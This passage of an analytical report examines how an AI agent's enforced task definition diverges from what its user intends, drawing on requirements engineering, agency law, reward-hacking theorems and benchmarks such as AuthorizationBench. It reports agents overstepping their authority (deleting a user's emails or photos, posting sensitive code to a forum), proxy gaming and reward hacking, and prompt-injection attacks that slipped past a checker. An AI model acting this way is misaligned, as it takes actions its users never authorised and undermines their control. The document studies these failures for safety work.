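Some requirements concern more than one trajectory. Suppose the traveller wants the agent's messages to the airline not to depend on anything in her medical records. Testing this requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it would have written if the records had been different, but a checker has only the trajectory that happened. Such a rule can't even be expressed in F, which is defined as a set of permitted trajectories.

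A refusal needn't end the task. Conseca's prototype gives up only after repeated refusals, up to ten. This helps the agent finish more tasks, but the guarantee doesn't cover task completion.

### From permitted actions to the desired result

The traveller wants to be in a meeting room by ten on Thursday. The agent can't put her there, and can only send requests to an airline's computer. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described the general relation between a machine's behaviour and the result people want from it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, published in 1997:

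K, S ⊢ R

- R is the *requirement*, which states what people want to be true in the world.
- S is the *specification*, which states how the machine must behave where it meets the world.
- K is *domain knowledge*, meaning facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does.
- The symbol ⊢ means that what stands on its left logically entails what stands on its right.

For the rebooking, let R be that she reaches the room by ten, and let S be that the agent buys only tickets with a scheduled landing by nine. S alone doesn't entail R, but it does together with a K that includes "flights land on schedule" and "the ride from the airport takes less than an hour". If fog delays the flight, K is false, and she misses the start. The agent still satisfied S, so inspecting its actions wouldn't reveal the fault.

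The hotel night is a different kind of failure. If R also rules out unnecessary nights away from home, true facts about flights and taxis won't close the gap, and S needs another condition. But if R doesn't mention such nights, the entailment can hold and the traveller will still be annoyed, because R is a written statement and can differ from what she wants, just as F can.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the dispute over it

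*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has the same structure, with a verifier added to establish the entailment.

| Role | Zave and Jackson | Guaranteed Safe AI | Rebooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result people want, in writing | Requirement, R | Safety specification | She reaches the room by ten |
| Facts about the world | Domain knowledge, K | World model | Flight times, the ride from the airport |
| What the machine does | Specification, S | The AI system's output | Only tickets that land by nine |
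| The link between them | Entailment | Verifier | Usually nobody proves it |

The word "specification" means different things in the two columns. In Guaranteed Safe AI it usually describes acceptable effects in the world, which Zave and Jackson would call a requirement. The definition F of a real agent's task tends to mix requirements and specifications. For example, "at most $200 more" limits a figure in a tool call, while "arrives before the meeting" is about the traveller's actual arrival.

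As the proposal points out, without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and not what happens afterwards. Its world model should therefore cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Since no model is perfect, the proposal includes a simple allowance for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

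(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per step and a task of 50 steps, this comes to about 95.1%, so the model can have nearly a 5% chance of failing the task.

Critics doubt that the structure makes the problem easier. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. He mainly objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because its advocates must now show that the world model is accurate enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

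He also argues that modern AI models, with billions of numerical parameters, are far too large for verification tools. This is a serious difficulty for proving anything about a model's inner workings, but it matters much less for an agent behind a checker, because the checker examines the agent's proposed action, not its parameters. The objection about moving the problem still applies fully to agents.

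DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the choice of specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a related proposal to make synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what all of human DNA does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a narrower goal, machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This seems feasible, because a program can compare an order with a list of known sequences. But one of the proposal's worked examples sets a much broader goal, rejecting any sequence that could help produce substances harmful to health. A proof about the list would not cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

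*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that specifications are difficult and offers several replies. One is that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to this approach. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers another approach with the same weakness, but it doesn't extend what any guarantee covers.

A better reply, at least for small tasks, is to use conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The designer keeps F well inside M and accepts that the agent will do less. Under the proposal, AI systems would also help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. Comparing candidates removed the hotel night in the earlier example, but only because the traveller was there to answer.

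On the world model, the defenders nearly accept the charge that they have moved the problem. They argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where outsiders can dispute them. They also suggest monitoring a running system for signs that its model is wrong. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure some property, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

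Both sides may be right, but about different tasks. Writing down a few facts about flights and a dozen conditions turns rebooking from a vague problem into a manageable one. The proposal also gives the example of a climate management system, whose specification is to ensure a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. That specification is about as vague as the wish it is meant to formalise, so nearly all of the work of formalising the wish remains.

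### A bound on leaving the intended scope

The relative guarantee limits how often the agent leaves F, and the traveller wants to know how often it leaves M. Simple probability connects the two. An agent whose trajectory falls outside M has either left F as well or stayed inside it, so

P(τ ∉ M) = P(τ ∉ F and τ ∉ M) + P(τ ∈ F and τ ∉ M)

The first term on the right can't exceed the probability of leaving F at all. Therefore

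P(outside M) ≤ P(outside F) + P(inside F but outside M)

The probabilities are taken over tasks, each with its own F and M, and over whatever the agent and the world do. The first term on the right is the rate of enforcement failure, which covers all three assumptions from the beginning of this section. The second is the rate at which the agent does something the definition permits but the person doesn't.

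Now suppose that F lies wholly within M for every task except a fraction q. In the tasks where it does, the agent can't be inside F and outside M. The second term is therefore at most q, whatever the agent does, and

P(outside M) ≤ P(outside F) + q

The step doesn't require the two kinds of failure to be independent. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Enforcement failure | q | Bound on leaving M |
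|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 5.01% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Making enforcement ten times better lowers the bound from 5.1% to 5.01%, and perfect enforcement lowers it only to 5%. Halving q instead lowers it to 2.6%. An engineer with these figures who wants to improve the guarantee should work on the definition.

Something similar happened in one of Muruaga's tests, in which he assumed the agent would cooperate with the attacker and inserted the attacker's tool call directly. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, 18 attacks (3%) succeeded despite his checker. In 14 of them, the attack used the same type of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, the list of forbidden pairs had no entry for reading and then deleting. By Muruaga's own classification of his system's failures, the checker applied its rules correctly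 every time, and the rules permitted the attacks. The 3% doesn't estimate q, because attacks are not ordinary requests.

The true q is probably higher than 5%, because a single unacceptable trajectory in F makes a task an exception. The four-condition rebooking is an exception because of one flight on Wednesday evening. Most definitions that are useful may fail this test, in which case q is close to 100% and the second bound is worthless. Estimating q would also require people's verdicts on many definitions, with all the limits that calibration sets have. The first bound still holds when q is high, but its second term then depends on how often the agent picks one of the bad trajectories that F permits, which depends on how it searches among them.

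Under-permission, M \ F, does not appear in the derivation. If F forbids the $210 flight on Thursday, the agent doesn't book it, and the traveller loses a good option, but the agent hasn't overstepped. This assumes that she accepts the point at which the agent stops, which is why the rule about cancelling the old ticket matters.

The checks can make the system considerably less useful. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, on 949 combinations of task and attack, with and without his checks. With them, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve such actions. When the system refused all such actions, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% for banking tasks, but only from 59.8% to 55.7% for travel tasks. With simulated approval, the rate for travel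 tasks didn't fall at all.

Under-permission can also make a bad outcome more likely without breaking the bound. The fare cap stops the agent from buying the $210 flight on Thursday, which the traveller would have chosen. The agent will then look for another flight, and the $190 one on Wednesday passes every check even though it involves a hotel night. q stays the same, because this task already counts as one in which F isn't wholly within M.

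## Why the definition falls short of the intent

Even a better translation of the traveller's sentence would have allowed the Wednesday flight, because she never mentioned hotels. Other gaps have other causes, and some would remain even if she spent an afternoon explaining what she wants.

### What the request leaves open

A request can leave something open in four ways:

- *Unsaid.* The traveller dislikes unnecessary hotel nights and would say so if anybody asked.
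- *Ambiguous.* "Rebook the trip" could mean the outbound flight alone, or the return flight and the hire car as well. She knows which she meant, but her words fit both.
- *Unforeseen.* A storm closes the airport, and the airline offers a flight to another city with a coach for the last 150 miles. It never occurred to her that a coach might be involved.
- *Undecided.* She could fly at five in the morning or spend a night in a hotel. She dislikes both and has never weighed one against the other.

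Anybody who thinks of the right question can settle what she left unsaid or ambiguous by asking her. Nobody will ask about the coach in advance, because nobody has thought of it. If someone asked about the early flight, she would have to decide then, so the definition has no earlier answer to match.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, which leaves both their rules and their aims incomplete. He imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but an electric toy car is a doubtful case. Hart used the term *open texture* for the way general words have clear cases and doubtful ones that they don't settle, and he thought careful drafting could never remove the doubtful ones. The lawmakers in his example wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars. They hadn't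 decided whether children's fun with toy cars was worth some noise, because the question hadn't come up. When it does, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

A program that enforces F will classify the toy car one way or the other, depending on what its author's wording happens to imply. The author can program it to escalate doubtful cases, but only those the author recognised as doubtful.

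If Hart is right, M is not always a definite set. It contains everything the traveller already accepts and nothing she already rejects, but there is no fact yet about whether the remaining trajectories belong to it. A definition that permits only what she already accepts lies within M however she settles the rest. How much a broader definition over-permits depends partly on decisions she hasn't made. Suppose that in 5 out of 100 tasks the definition permits something the person would clearly reject, and that in another 20 it permits something the person hasn't decided about. Then q, the fraction of tasks in which F does not lie wholly within M, could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

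### Why contracts are incomplete

Anyone who hires another person faces a similar problem, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their findings to AI. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

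Several of the reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect carry over to task definitions. The examples on the right apply them to the rebooking.

| Why a contract is incomplete | The rebooking |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Nobody thinks of the storm and the coach |
| Writing further terms costs more than it is worth | The traveller won't spend an hour specifying a single flight |
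| A court couldn't observe or verify the condition | The checker can't measure whether she will be too tired to negotiate |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | She leaves the return flight open until the vendor says how long the meeting will last |
| The parties expect a third party to fill the gap | The company leaves international flights to its travel desk |

As in the tiredness example, a gap can remain even after she has said everything, because F can contain only conditions a program can check. Leaving the return flight or an international flight open, by contrast, is a deliberate and often sensible choice. The definition can then forbid those bookings until somebody decides, which causes some under-permission but no over-permission.

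Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in an AI system's stated objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". People manage with incomplete contracts because the written terms are only part of the agreement. In an example Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human mover with the same written terms walks around the vase. She takes the contract to include an *implied term* about breakages, and she expects to pay for the vase, lose work or feel ashamed if she ignores that term.

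### How the law fills the gap

The law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf, has a general rule about how far such implied terms extend. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal (the person she acts for) has said or done, that the principal wishes her to act as she does. An AI system is not an agent in this sense, because the legal definition requires an agent to be a person, so the rule serves here only as an analogy.

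Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, quotes a fuller version of the rule. An agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, as well as acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them when she decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an expression, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the expression means what a reasonable person in her position would take it to mean, given the context and the facts she has notice of.

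The scope of an agent's authority therefore doesn't have to be written out in full. A driver asked to take a package across the country may buy fuel at the sender's expense. In another of the casebook's examples, Paul engages Adam to buy some rare gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase contract for them. But the seller, an old enemy of Paul's, inserts a clause that sends any claim over bullying at school to arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept it, because no reasonable person would think that Paul's wish for books extended to his right to a trial over something unrelated. The casebook compares this with a real case in which a lawyer engaged for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to do so.

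Authority can also end without anybody revoking it. According to the American Law Institute's text, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If a human assistant is comparing flights and hears that the vendor has canceled the meeting, her authority to buy a ticket presumably ends. A checker that has stored "arrive before ten on Thursday" would still allow the purchase.

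For the Wednesday flight, the answer depends on what the assistant knows. If the traveller has told her before about hating unnecessary hotel nights, the assistant can't reasonably believe the traveller wants this booking, even though it meets all four conditions. If the assistant has never heard this, she might have authority to book the flight even though the traveller would be unhappy with it. The legal scope therefore differs from M, because it covers what the agent could reasonably take the principal to want. The principal thus bears some of the risk of not having spoken up.

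### Can a program apply the legal standard?

The standard is easy enough to write in symbols. Let m be everything the principal has said and done to instruct the agent, and let nₜ be the facts the agent has notice of at time t. The actions within her authority at that time are then

Aₜ = { a : a reasonable person who has m and nₜ would believe that the principal wants a done }

The formula specifies what a checker would have to decide, but not how to decide it. Like the oracles of Siu and colleagues, its "reasonable person" stands for a judgement that no fixed procedure computes. Developers could ask a language model to estimate that judgement, but then any guarantee would cover only the model's estimates.

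Parts of the standard are more manageable. A program can withdraw permission to buy a ticket when the calendar shows that the meeting has been cancelled. For common tasks, experts could list the usual incidental acts, such as paying for fuel on a delivery. Decided cases could be labelled examples for calibrating a model, though most concern disputes serious enough to reach a court.

Timing is another obstacle. An enforcement program has to allow or block every action before it happens, usually within seconds, whereas a court hears arguments from both sides about one disputed action after it happens, then decides who bears the loss.

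Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all the missing social norms into the definition is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, "Never knock over a vase" would be the wrong rule if the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients and the mover had no time to go around the vase. They conjecture that AI systems will need a way to consult norms outside their own instructions, as the mover does, but they leave open how to build it.

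### A claimed proof that the gap can never close

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* H(O) measures how uncertain the correct verdict O is for a randomly chosen case. The *mutual information* I(O; S) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification S removes. Young's theorem is that, if the correct verdict is defined outside the specification,

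I(O; S) < H(O)

If the theorem held for authorisation, with M supplying the correct verdicts, F would always leave some of them uncertain.

The proof sketch rests on the assumption that anything external to the specification contains information the specification lacks. O is external, so the specification can't determine it completely, as perfect capture would require. The whole theorem depends on this assumption, because the weaker statement that I(O; S) can't exceed H(O) is true of any two quantities.

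That premise is false in general. Suppose only two flights exist, and the traveller accepts the Thursday one and rejects the Wednesday one. Her preference is external because it is in her head and not in the program, but the definition "only the Thursday flight" matches it exactly. If each flight is equally likely to come up, H(O) and I(O; S) are both one bit. An external truth may contain information that the specification lacks, but the theorem was supposed to prove that it does.

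Young also proposes the ratio I(O; S) / H(O) as a measure of safety, where a higher value means a better-aligned system. But mutual information doesn't depend on which answer is called "yes". The definition "only the Wednesday flight" gets every verdict wrong but would also score a perfect 1, because reversing its verdicts gives the correct ones.

The conclusion may still be right for a concept as broad as harm. Young's example is a medical triage AI that must choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, where it is unclear which choice minimises harm. But the difficulty there seems to be the one Hart describes, that no settled answer exists, whereas the theorem assumes a definite correct verdict for every case. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions others could challenge. For a small task, the argument does not rule out a definition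 that fits the intent exactly. Ordinary problems such as storms, ambiguous words and the time needed for drafting are better reasons to expect a gap.

### Why a small gap can matter

How much a small difference between F and M matters depends on what the agent is trying to achieve inside F. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a result from economics that when a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. The pay scheme affects creativity even though creativity isn't part of the scheme.

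Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this pattern into a mathematical model with four main assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are scarce. Raising one attribute uses them up, and lowering another frees them.
- The agent's objective, called the *proxy*, counts only some of the L attributes.
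- The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy again.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The system starts with low values for these two and high values for the other two, and it keeps the two values within each pair equal as it changes them.

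| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half, improving the proxy also raises the true value, which reaches its highest possible level. After that, the agent keeps improving the proxy by sacrificing everything the proxy leaves out, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. Anyone who evaluated the system only up to the midpoint would have concluded that the proxy worked.

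The loss stops at 14.1 here because, with squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the true value can fall below any given level under stronger conditions. Lowering an attribute must always free resources, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The possible states that are reasonably good must also form a bounded region, so that the agent can't raise or lower any attribute without limit and still leave the person satisfied. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before.

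These conditions mostly fail for a rebooking. The number of flights is limited, and on the worst trip that meets the four conditions, the traveller may lose some sleep, miss a night at home and have to pay for a hotel. Permissions also help by limiting how much worse an omitted attribute can get. An agent without access to the traveller's mailbox can't damage it to get a cheaper fare. The model is more worrying for open-ended tasks with broad access, such as "increase our sales".

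Adding the missing attributes to the objective may not be enough, because an agent can value every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents, taking up Neth's objection that a proxy may include everything people value and merely simplify it. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate, its best plan can be to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied people. Similarly, a rebooking agent that counts hotel nights but treats each as equivalent to a $5 saving would still choose Wednesday if the fare were $6 lower.

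Cross and colleagues also show that an agent can agree with people about most outcomes and still choose the worst one. In another example, an agent controls two railway switches, which it can leave in four configurations. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1.0, so it chooses the collision despite being right about 75% of the configurations. For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that a proxy with this flaw exists however closely it must match human values and however rarely it may depart from them, because a narrow spike of error at the worst state is enough to produce the flaw.

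They acknowledge that the result proves existence, not likelihood, and that the proxy in their proof is not particularly natural. The result still matters for testing. If developers test a definition on randomly chosen trajectories, they will rarely see a small region of bad ones, but an agent that searches for the highest score may go straight to it.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward *unhackable* if no change in the agent's policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner.

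An incomplete objective can be safe. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the owner agrees or is indifferent. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

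But the proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, while the owner gives them 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem arises in every environment their model covers. If the agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value, which makes it useless. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't change this.

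The argument is simplest if the agent can pick one of two policies by a weighted coin toss at the start:

1. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. Varying the weights of the coin gives a continuous scale between them.
2. Find the point on this scale that matches some other policy in true reward, and the point that matches it in proxy reward.
3. If the two points differ, any mixture between them ranks above the policy by one reward and below it by the other, so the proxy is hackable.
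4. If the points coincide for every policy, the two rewards produce the same ranking.

Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the number of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues first stated that one always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently, but this was slightly too strong. With only two policies, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, reverse the order or rank them equally, and none of these is a useful proxy that differs from the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement. It represents each policy as a point determined by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and requires that the points don't all lie on one line.

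For an agent whose output must pass a checker, F limits which policies are available, and Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the policies or the optimisation. But even if F leaves only a short list of flights, the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the agent's own way of ranking flights is one.

Their standard is also very strict, as they acknowledge. Ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if no agent would ever come across them. For example, it doesn't matter much that a dishwashing reward undervalues solving climate change, because no robot will solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, counting reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. By this test, the agent's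 rebooking would be reward hacking only if it left the traveller worse off than an ordinary booking would.

### How often the agent enters the gap

The bound on leaving M adds the rate of enforcement failure to the probability that the agent stays inside F but outside M. That second probability can be split into two factors:

P(inside F but outside M) = q × r

Here q is the same fraction as before, and the new factor, r, is the chance that the agent does something the person wouldn't accept in a task where F permits it. The equation is exact because F permits nothing unacceptable in the remaining tasks. If q is close to 100%, as it may be for many useful definitions, the product is close to r.

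The definition and the person's intent determine q, but r also depends on how the agent chooses. Cross and colleagues use a formula that makes this easy to calculate. If the agent picks each option x with probability p(x) when it isn't optimising at all, then with optimising power k it picks x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(k · g(x))

where g(x) is the score that the agent gives x. At k = 0 the score makes no difference, and as k grows the agent concentrates on the options with the highest scores.

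Suppose F permits 100 bookings, all equally likely at first, and only the Wednesday flight lies outside M. The agent prefers low fares, so it gives the Wednesday flight a score of 1. For simplicity, assume it gives all the others 0. Then r = e^k / (99 + e^k). Assume also that 5% of tasks are like this one and that in the rest F lies within M.

| Optimising power k | r | q | q × r |
|---|---|---|---|
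| 0 | 1.0% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 5% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 5% | 5.0% |

The definition and the traveller's wishes are the same in every row. Only the search becomes more thorough, and the agent ends up outside M about 100 times as often. A company that measured this rate with a weak agent and then installed a stronger one could badly underestimate how often the new agent ends up outside M.

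If the Wednesday flight had the lowest score instead of the highest, r would fall towards zero as k grew. So a thorough search is dangerous only if unwanted options tend to score well. There is some reason to expect this, because the things a definition omits often take money or effort to provide. Flights at convenient times tend to be more expensive, so an agent that compares only fares will tend to choose inconvenient ones.

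The evidence is mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite an experimental study that built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five of them. They also describe cases in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed. However, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped their authorisation about equally often at low and high reasoning effort, in 19.3% and 19.1% of runs. Those agents worked without an enforced definition, so the figures don't measure r, but they suggest that more reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent overstep more often.

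### An agent that cares about the intent

All the figures for r depend on how the agent scores bookings. If it scored them as the traveller would, it would put the Wednesday flight near the bottom, and a more thorough search would make the agent safer. This is the natural reply to the theorems about proxies. An agent that understands what the traveller wants and cares about it has no reason to exploit the gap, just as the human mover doesn't look for vases that the contract omits. It would treat F as an outer limit and choose within it on her behalf, so r could be close to zero even if q were 100%.

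The reply depends on the agent having enough evidence to work out what she wants. That is plausible for some of what she left unsaid, since her past bookings may show that she avoids hotel nights. For the storm and the coach, the agent has to guess as a sensible assistant would. She hasn't formed a preference between the early flight and the hotel, so however well the agent understands her, it must either make that decision or leave it to her.

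It also assumes that the agent acts on what it understands. An agent could correctly predict that she would object to the hotel night and book it anyway, if its training had rewarded low fares. The mover's wages, reputation and conscience give her reasons to protect the vase. An AI agent has no wages to lose, and it is hard to establish from outside whether its training has given it anything like a conscience. Even an agent that cares about everything its user cares about can go wrong if it weighs those things differently, as the restaurant's agent did.

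Finally, the reply assumes that the agent still controls its own choices. An attacker who hijacks it with a planted instruction can look for the trajectories in F that the traveller would most object to, so r then depends on the attacker's aims and skill.

The agent is guaranteed to stay inside F whatever its motives, but a low r depends on those motives. An engineer who relies on the agent's judgement to keep r low needs evidence about that judgement. A clean checker log isn't enough, because booking the Wednesday flight also produces a clean log. Good judgement also can't make up for under-permission, because the checker refuses the Thursday flight above the fare cap even if the agent understands that the traveller would prefer it.

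## How well agents keep to a scope stated in words

When nobody enforces a formal definition, the scope depends entirely on how the agent interprets the instruction and its context. Its interpretation also matters when an enforced definition allows more than one choice, such as when several flights meet all four rebooking conditions.

Let M′ be the set of trajectories that the agent takes to be authorised. Like F, M′ is a translation of the instruction, but nothing outside the agent blocks a trajectory that leaves it. The agent can therefore end up outside M, the scope the person intended, in two ways:

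- *Misreading*: the trajectory lies in M′ but not in M. The agent does something it takes to be allowed, and it is mistaken. This is a gap in translation.
- *Crossing*: the trajectory lies in neither set. The agent has read the instruction correctly on this point and oversteps anyway, so a better translation wouldn't help.

In the imagined case of Emily, who asked which emails she could archive or delete, the agent deleted some promotions itself. It may have misread her question as a request to delete the obvious ones too, or it may have understood that she only wanted a list and deleted them anyway because it thought nobody would miss them. Her mailbox would look the same in both cases. A clearer instruction could prevent the misreading, but preventing an agent from knowingly exceeding a request takes enforcement or a change in how developers train it.

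### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, instructions from the user, and finally defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless one of these sources grants it. Under these rules, an instruction in an email to empty the mailbox can't widen the scope of Emily's agent.

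The model should respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. A later message replaces an earlier one from the same source if it contradicts the earlier message or makes it irrelevant. If it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters. Suppose the traveller writes "Don't buy anything until I've agreed to it" and, two messages later, "The Thursday one looks good." Under this rule, the agent should keep the ban in mind, but the rule doesn't settle whether her remark lifts it.

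OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the chain of command also covers underspecified instructions. This matters most for agents, which OpenAI expects to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. These two duties can conflict. For example, a traveller may let an agent choose a flight, and the agent may choose one that requires a hotel night.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes the risk that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, which is close to what happened to the family photographs in the Claude Cowork case. It lists this risk under "misaligned goals", along with models that pursue the wrong objective because of misalignment and models that a third party has misled. The category therefore includes misreading and at least some crossing. One of OpenAI's remedies, asking clarifying questions, mainly helps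 with misreading.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently beneficial behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge (including of the context), or a lack of wisdom in turning good values and knowledge into good actions. Harmful values may lead an agent to cross a stated scope, and limited knowledge of the context can clearly lead it to misread one.

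Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. It wants Claude's helpfulness to go beyond naive instruction-following and reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". A model that cares about a traveller's intentions has a reason to avoid the hotel night even if she didn't say to. But the same care could also encourage a model to overstep. Deleting Emily's promotions arguably served her interests, and the main objection is that the decision was hers.

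Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify. It thinks rules make most sense where errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Limits on what an agent may delete or spend often seem to fit that description.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. Finding out how far agents fall short requires tests.

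### When the instruction only implies the limit

Zhang and colleagues tested limits that follow from an instruction but that nobody spells out. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, describes each task by a *contract* with three parts:

- *I*, the instruction in the user's words.
- *C*, the completion criteria, any one of which counts as finishing the task.
- *O*, one or more unauthorised actions, based on a documented case in which an agent overstepped.

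In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. Posting to the forum through the user's account is in O, the benchmark's list of unauthorised actions. In one run, the agent reported the correct fix but had also published sensitive code in a forum reply. It had therefore both completed the task and overstepped, which an AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, assessed separately. Any trajectory that includes an action from O lies outside M, but a trajectory can also leave M in ways that O doesn't list, so the benchmark can miss other unauthorised actions.

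Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases and varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare. The agent can complete every task without overstepping, and no access control stops it from taking the unauthorised action. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses anything in O, but doesn't mention the limit unless asked.

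They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses*, the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools. Each of the 24 combinations attempted every task once, which gave 6,864 trajectories. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both in OpenAI's harness at high effort. The harness can also matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

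| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.0% |

Reasoning effort makes almost no difference to the overall rate of overstepping, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, and both changes are statistically significant. More reasoning could help a model notice a limit or justify ignoring one, but the benchmark doesn't show which happened.

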